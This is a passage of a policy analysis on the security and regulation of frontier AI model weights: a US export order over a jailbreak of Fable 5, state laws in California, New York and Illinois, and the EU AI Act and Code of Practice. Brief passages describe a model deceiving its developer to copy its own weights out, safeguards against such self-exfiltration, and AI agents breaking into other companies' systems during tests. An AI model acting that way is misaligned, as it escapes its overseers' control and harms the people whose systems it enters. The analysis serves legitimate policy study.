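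The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

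Anthropic described the same finding as narrow, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. But it objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

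Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because each side had an interest in having its version believed and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Some of the disagreement may also have been about how much risk is acceptable, which a technical test can't settle. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

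Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had a new classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous material. The classifier could reduce misuse by customers but, like other safeguards that run on the developer's servers, it would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

### A letter instead of a rule

Commerce used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, named after regulations that require a company to get a licence once BIS has informed it that it needs one. Such a letter is confidential, applies only to the company that receives it and can take effect immediately, whereas a general rule is published and applies to everyone who exports the items it describes. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

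Rozenshtein contrasts these letters with ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a proposal and take comments before it acts. The letters differ less from the 2025 rule in this respect, because export law exempts BIS from that procedure and the bureau invited comments only after issuing the rule. The bigger difference is that a published rule's criteria apply to everyone, so a company can check whether its model is covered and whether its rivals face the same duty.

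| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any exporter of covered weights | Anthropic |
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Foreign use through a chatbot or programming interface | No new limits | Licence required |
| Foreign employees of US companies | Exempt | Included |
| Security of stored weights | Conditions on some copies abroad | No conditions reported |
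| Time to comply | Four months, or a year for the security conditions | Hours |

Commerce's legal basis for the letter was also unusual. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review essay examines its two main authorities. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and Commerce did not identify any such use in the letter. The other is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

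### Whether using a model counts as an export

Even if Commerce could control the two models, it had to show that using one over the internet was an export. A user in France who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this is not a "release" of the model's technology under the regulations. In 2016 BIS said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The essay adds that the order may conflict with an exemption for widely disseminated software.

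Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities in this way. If access lets a rival reproduce much of a model, the legal line between using it and receiving it looks rather artificial. But in a similar case under the existing regulations, BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

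Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. That reading would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which was in dispute. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Loveless presents the broader argument for the order, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern.

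In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing controls don't normally cover such use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The legal case is strongest for the weights, because they are the controlled technology and an employee who can copy them receives that technology. But a control limited to weights would affect hardly any of Anthropic's customers. It would mainly exclude foreign staff, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the model.

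### Whether rivals faced the same treatment

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, Commerce treated similar hazards differently. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. HSF Kramer confirmed in July that the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, another developer could have received a narrower letter without the public knowing, though a shutdown on the scale of Fable 5's would have been much harder to hide.

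A consistent policy could explain the difference if officials ask every developer to fix a serious jailbreak or withdraw the model, and only Anthropic refused. But Commerce published no such standard, so a rival could not know which flaw would trigger a letter or how to avoid one. Anthropic's other disputes with the administration also make the order look less neutral. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as vindication.

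The order may also make developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic had shown officials its model early and still had to withdraw it. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary a pre-release review is when the government can follow it with export controls. A developer might now share less, or share more to try to avoid a similar order. The case supports either reaction, since officials apparently acted on a partner's jailbreak rather than on anything they found in the preview.

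### Poor security at home

Export law applies when technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. A developer that stores its weights on a poorly secured server in Texas has not sent them to anyone, so it needs no licence, even if the risk of theft is high. If a foreign intelligence service then copies the weights, that service has taken them abroad unlawfully, but the developer generally hasn't exported them. American criminals who stole the weights and ran them in Ohio would not have exported them either.

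Suppose an American company kept one copy of a covered model's weights in Texas and another in Singapore, which was not on the list of partners. Under the 2025 rule, the company would have had to ensure that the Singapore facility met the security conditions to use the licence exception for that copy. The rule set no such conditions for the Texas copy, although the weights were the same, so that copy could have been easier to steal.

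The rule might still have improved security indirectly. Companies could avoid the paperwork by keeping fewer copies of the weights abroad, which would reduce the chances of a leak. Deemed-export rules can also force a company to track who can open a controlled file. But they sort staff by nationality, which is a crude guide to who might steal, since an American employee with money troubles could be a greater risk than a foreign colleague with a clean record. The 2025 rule waived the deemed-export requirement for people working at companies headquartered in the United States or partner countries. This let foreign researchers keep working but gave up most of the indirect protection.

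### After publication

Export controls largely stop applying to model weights once a developer publishes them. Under the 2025 rule, a company might have needed a licence to send weights to a customer in Brazil, but it could have posted the same file online without one. BIS defended this exemption by arguing that open models helped small companies and safety researchers, and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now" and left room to revise that judgment.

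The bureau was following a 2024 report from another part of Commerce, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), on whether to restrict open models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the part of the report on policy options, discussed export controls, bans on wide distribution, and staged releases, in which a developer widens access gradually as it learns about the risks. Restrictions could make it harder for hostile groups to adapt a biological model, or for rival states to build on American work. But they would also hamper outside safety research and might drive developers abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters also objected on free-speech grounds. The report favoured monitoring the risks and preparing to act if the evidence changed.

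Controls imposed before publication could keep a dangerous file from spreading. But Just Security argues that they would destroy open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, and that they would do little about misuse inside the United States. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only makes people look for it elsewhere. The answer depends on how far ahead the restricted model is, since delaying its release achieves little once people can download an equivalent.

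Once a model's weights are published, the government has to control something other than the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint because anyone running or retraining a large model at scale needs many of them. Chip controls are much less useful against a small group that needs to run a model only a few times.

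Export law is hard to apply to Chinese open models because their weights enter the United States rather than leave it. Some administration officials nevertheless suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could punish a Chinese developer or discourage American companies from working with it, but they could not retrieve weights already downloaded.

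## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

No federal rule sets a security standard for the weights that a developer keeps in the United States. Three states have come closer by requiring the largest developers to publish their practices for protecting weights and to follow them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of these laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027.

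The three laws are worded similarly, partly because New York changed its own to match California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's SB 53. Illinois then adopted most of the same text and added audits.

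| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but security practices and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Weight-security duty | Publish and follow practices for "unreleased" weights | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
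| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline for the report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
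| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models and counts the compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on such models is ten times lower. Specialised biological models, including those at universities, would mostly fall outside the state laws.

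These laws impose duties on whoever trained the model. A cloud company or contractor that only stores a copy is not a "frontier developer", so it has no duties under them. A company that licenses a finished model and retrains it lightly probably isn't covered either, at least in California and New York, where the definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

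### A duty that the developer writes

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten required topics is how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The laws do not specify a security level, a list of controls or the types of attacker to defend against. A developer could satisfy this clause by describing and maintaining defences that stop only amateur hackers, even if a criminal group could easily take the weights.

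Other parts of the framework might raise the standard. The developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risks, which the laws define to include risks from its "storage" of a model, so a risk assessment that ignored theft would have an obvious gap. The developer must also explain its approach to national standards and industry best practices, so RAND's list of SL3 controls could become a benchmark if enough companies adopted it. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and it could presumably explain why it had chosen a lower standard.

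The duty has some force because the Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer fails to follow its own framework. Such a case would be simpler than an FTC deception case because the state would not have to show that the company had misled consumers. But as with FTC enforcement, developers have an incentive to promise little. The laws reduce that incentive slightly by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to publicly justify its decision to exclude some insiders from its ASL-3 standard.

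Developers can redact details to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This exception is sensible because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, but it could leave the public unable to tell an SL2 developer from an SL3 one.

None of the laws defines "unreleased", so it is also somewhat unclear which weights the duty covers. The word could mean weights that the developer has not published. The duty would then cover a closed model even if millions of people used it through a chatbot. Or it could mean the weights of models that are not yet on the market, in which case the duty would end at launch, even though losing the weights would be just as dangerous then.

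The broader meaning seems to fit the text better. The laws define "model weight" separately and use "deploy" for making a model available to customers, which suggests that releasing weights is different from deploying a model. But they also require developers to publish each model's "release date", which closed models have too. A regulation or court ruling may have to settle the question. Under either reading, the clause excludes open weights.

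### One theft in three states

The reporting rules are stricter about timing than about theft. Each law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose thieves take a large developer's weights in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force:

1. **1 February.** An intruder copies the weights of a closed model, and the developer notices on 10 February. Nobody has been hurt, so it owes no report to any of the three states.
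2. **3 May.** Someone uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft now meets the definition, although the developer does not know about the death.
3. **10 May, 9 a.m.** Police give the developer evidence that its model was involved. This is enough for a reasonable belief, so the clock starts in New York and Illinois.
4. **13 May, 9 a.m.** The developer's reports are due at the New York office, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois Attorney General.
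5. **20 May.** The developer's own investigators confirm the link.
6. **25 May or 4 June.** The California report is due 15 days after the developer "discovers" the incident. SB 53 does not define discovery, so the deadline depends on whether the police evidence was enough or the clock started with the confirmation.

All three laws also set a shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In this example, the rule could apply on 10 May if more attacks seemed likely. Read literally, it would not apply in February, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights does not become one until somebody is hurt. Under that definition, even a developer that knew a terrorist group had its weights would not have to give the 24-hour notice.

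A theft that injures no one can still become reportable. If a stolen model caused more than $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack it carried out without meaningful human oversight, that could count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Another reportable category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that used deception to copy its own weights outside the company might therefore trigger a report before anyone was harmed, but a spy's theft of the same file would not.

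New York's RAISE Act originally had a better rule for theft. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the first version counted unauthorised disclosure of weights as a reportable incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amendments replaced this definition with California's, removing a duty that could have warned officials before a thief used the weights.

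The New York office might be able to restore some of that protection, because it can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer would object that the legislature had already chosen a narrower definition. Employees may also tell the state about a theft. California and Illinois protect employees who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. New York's final act does not include this protection for employees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

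Reporting an incident to all three states takes developers little extra work. Each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, so a developer could send the same page to all three within 72 hours. The states can instead accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though New York would still require copies and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that came with independent audits. No mandatory federal rule for frontier developers exists yet, but one could follow from the Super Intelligence Force's work on breach notices.

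The agencies that receive the reports are less obviously suited to the job. The agencies in California and Illinois mainly handle emergencies, but New York's financial regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017, so it has experience judging companies' defences. All three states can, but don't have to, pass reports to the federal government, which knows far more about foreign intelligence services.

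### What the audits would check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency section, including its security practices for weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives January 2027 as the start of the security duty, but the statute delays the whole framework by another year.

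The auditor gets unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the requirements, along with a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and copy nothing, which is reasonable, since an auditor's files could otherwise become another target. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

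This would be a real improvement on unverified company claims. But the audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework, and a weak framework is easier to follow than a strong one. An SL2 developer could pass every year while an SL4 developer failed for missing one of its more demanding targets. The auditor also needs experience with experts in the "safety of frontier models", but a firm could meet that requirement and be excellent at testing models for dangerous biological knowledge without knowing how a spy would copy the weights.

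Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, addressed who should carry out AI audits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection from liability. These measures could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither version required developers to have their weight security audited.

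### The revenue line

Two developers with equally dangerous models can have very different legal duties. Suppose both have trained frontier models that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one had revenue of $600 million last year and the other $400 million. The first must publish and follow security practices for its weights, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. The second has none of these duties, but it must still publish basic facts about its models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines for breaking those rules apply only to large developers, so the second faces no fine even if it fails to report a theft of weights that results in death.

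Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing falls below the revenue threshold, and a fast-growing company is covered only in the year after its sales pass it. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so a large technology company can't avoid the duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

California's exemption depends on a developer's revenue rather than on how advanced its models are, so small companies at the frontier get it too. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which was reasonable because many security costs are the same whatever a company's size and take a bigger share of a small developer's budget. It also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.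 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with the aim of covering "well-resourced" developers. Spending would be a better measure of a developer's resources than revenue.

The penalties are small for companies above the revenue threshold. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Bad publicity after a proven violation, or the risk that an injured person would use the violation as evidence in court, may be a stronger deterrent.

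### Regulating companies instead of models

The state laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes dropping the test of the model and regulating large developers as organisations, as American law does with banks and insurers. It suggests that regulation could be triggered by a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute, for example.

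They first argue that training compute is a flawed basis for a threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better when it had more computing time to work on a question, so its training compute was a weaker guide to its abilities. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. If states decided differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, and developers could try to stay just under it. The three state laws share a threshold but don't settle these details, so this could still happen.

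Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks come from the company's conduct as a whole rather than from any one model. They mention the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders. The argument is a good one for weight security too, because a developer usually keeps many models on the same network, with the same staff, so it makes little sense to examine one model's defences in isolation.

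If a small company has a model as capable as a large one's, exempting it gives thieves an easier target. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this objection by arguing that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms make them. A threshold based on spending would also cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which the states' revenue threshold misses.

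But Ball and Ramakrishnan's own evidence suggests this answer will get weaker. They note that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. Both came from OpenAI, which any sensible spending trigger would cover, but if capable models keep getting cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build them too. A spending trigger would also fail to cover hosts and contractors. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only kind, so a legislature could regulate the general conduct of large developers and separately require anyone who stores sufficiently dangerous weights to protect them. It would then need a way to measure the danger, which their proposal was partly meant to avoid.

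### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. The article also says that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

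Political pressure has worked better than litigation in at least one case. Utah's HB 286 had the same compute threshold as the California, New York and Illinois laws and a similar revenue threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to a Republican leader in the state senate to oppose the bill, and that it then died there.

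Congress could override the states far more securely through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law, but it has been reluctant so far. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years instead. The draft would also put existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

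The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on disclosing risks, reporting incidents or undergoing outside audits. Those areas include nearly everything in the three state laws that affects weight security. On 19 November Trahan outlined a different approach, called floor preemption, which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that the full text was not yet public.

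The November elections made a broad override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, starting in January. But Trump could veto a bill that left strong state rules in place, so Congress may not pass anything soon, and all three state laws stand for now.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a December panel that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would be especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra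 tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

The estimate concerns state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of security rules that apply to a handful of developers. Levi and colleagues describe the frontier laws as part of an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a common state model in the same three statutes, and the statutes' wording supports that view. A developer that met the Illinois requirements, described its practices in enough detail for New York and filed its reports within 72 hours would meet most of what all three laws require on weight security.

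Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Illinois Governor Pritzker made this argument when he signed SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, defended states as places to test different approaches and called three years "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should match the strongest state protections rather than remove them.

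Fiefia also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Weight theft fits that description well, because someone who copies weights from a server in California can use them against people anywhere. Experts worry most about theft by foreign governments, which state officials have little means of tracking. So the case for a national standard is stronger for weight security than for most AI rules. But if Congress overrode the states without setting its own security requirement, the three laws' modest protections would disappear, and developers without government contracts would be subject mostly to voluntary commitments.

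A federal floor would avoid that problem, although somebody would have to judge which rules are more protective. Suppose federal law required a report within 72 hours, but only of thefts that had injured someone, while a state gave developers 15 days to report every theft. The federal rule would be faster, but for weights the state rule would usually be more useful, because it would also cover thefts that hadn't yet injured anyone, so officials might still have time to prevent harm.

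## The European Union's AI Office and the United Kingdom's sector regulators

The American states require security practices only from developers above a revenue threshold, and let each developer choose which attackers to defend against. The European Union bases its security duty on the model, regardless of the developer's revenue or headquarters location, and gives one regulator the power to enforce it. The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries, and none of them is responsible for checking how developers protect their model weights.

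### How a model comes under the EU duty

The EU's AI Act sets light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

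A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

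This approach solves part of the problem with compute thresholds, because officials can add a small model that turns out to be dangerous. But some of the criteria measure how widely a model is used rather than how dangerous it is. For example, the act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That is a sensible sign of how many people a faulty model could harm, but it has little to do with what a thief could do with the weights.

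The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model that designs proteins would probably fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was. The act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Most of the duties apply only when a developer puts its model on the European market, so a model used only internally may not be covered.

### The duty in Article 55

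Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* sets out. The duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or as part of a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. Another recital mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights. Recitals help courts interpret the act but do not impose duties themselves.

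The location of a copy matters much less here than under American export controls. A company that sells a model in Europe must protect the weights on its server in Texas as well as those in Frankfurt, whether or not it has a government contract.

Article 55 of the AI Act places the duty to secure model weights only on the provider, which is usually the company that trained the model. A cloud company that stores the weights has no such duty, so the provider has to secure that copy through its contract with the cloud company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A bank that licensed a finished model and ran it on its own servers would not normally be a provider, even though a thief could steal the weights from those servers.

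Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duty, while newer ones had to comply from the start. Most of the older models are less capable, so the delay probably adds little risk, but until the deadline two equally hazardous models can lawfully have different protection.

### The security commitment in the Code of Practice

"Adequate" is a vague standard, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter covers physical security and insider threats as well as cybersecurity, and applies throughout a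 model's life.

A company that signs the chapter must set a security goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect what the model can do now and is likely to be able to do later. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which is aimed at criminal groups and insiders. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so the company makes the first judgement about whether to expect them. It could decide not to, though that would be hard to justify for a leading model.

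The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- strict limits on which people and software can reach the weights, and physical controls at data centres
- background checks on staff and contractors with access
- safeguards against a model copying its own weights out of the company
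- security reviews and simulated attacks to test the defences

A company can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, and can phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. The register may be the most valuable item, because a company can't protect a copy it has forgotten.

The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A developer that publishes a systemic-risk model under an open licence must still assess its dangers. The Code also exempts a closed model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The January 2025 US export rule had a similar exemption based on training compute. Comparing capabilities is more accurate than comparing compute, but harder. A model could be worse than open models at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen, and exempting it would be a mistake.

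Signatories must also report thefts sooner than the American states require. Under the Code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The Commission could therefore warn other governments before a thief has worked out how to use the weights.

### Companies that did not sign

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

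A company that declines to sign the Code of Practice must still provide the protection that Article 55 requires, because the duty comes from the act. Signatories can rely on the Code to prove compliance until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Companies that don't sign may use "other appropriate methods", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but must persuade the Commission that these are adequate. The Commission has suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and has warned them to expect more requests for information.

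In practice, the level of protection could still differ. A company outside the Code could argue that "adequate" means less than the Code's list, and the question will stay open until the Commission or a court decides a case. It could also argue that it need not report a theft that has harmed no one, since the act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Even two signatories with equally dangerous models could set different security goals, with only one aiming to keep out foreign spies, unless the AI Office objected.

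### The first enforcement steps

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it has been able to do through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would protect the public from a harmful model, but it would not make the weights more secure, because the developer would still have them.

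Fines are a better tool for weight security. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that a developer with poor safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than any of the American state laws allow.

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. One set of questions covered safety and security, including how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other covered copyright and training data. Companies must answer and can be fined for incorrect or misleading replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken any rule.

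Published accounts do not make clear how many companies received the security questions. Mondaq reports that "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions, while Rhein-Zeitung gives that figure for all the requests together. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She also warned that terrorists could one day obtain highly capable models.

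The requests were prompted by misbehaviour by models rather than any theft of weights. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Both developers told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This suggests the developers and the Commission were working together reasonably well even before the Commission could impose fines. But the AI Office may concentrate on rogue agents and put off the slower work of checking access controls.

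The Commission's powers are also better suited to testing models than to inspecting buildings. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code, but the AI Act gives it no express power to search the developer's data centres. It may therefore have to judge weight security largely from documents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself. If officials kept copies of the weights there, this could add to the risk of theft, as the American reviews could.

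### What stays with other European authorities

National authorities, rather than the Commission, enforce the act's rules for most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool or a medical device. But the AI Office handles systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. This division is only a limited problem for weight security, because the Commission still enforces the duty to protect a systemic-risk model when a national authority regulates a product that contains it.

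Cybersecurity law divides oversight more awkwardly. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, requires medium and large companies in listed sectors to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The sectors include cloud computing and data centres, so NIS2 covers many of the companies that host model weights but fall outside Article 55. A national authority supervises each cloud company, usually in the country where the company has its main European office. The AI Office in Brussels could therefore question a developer about its weights while an Irish regulator oversees the company that stores them.

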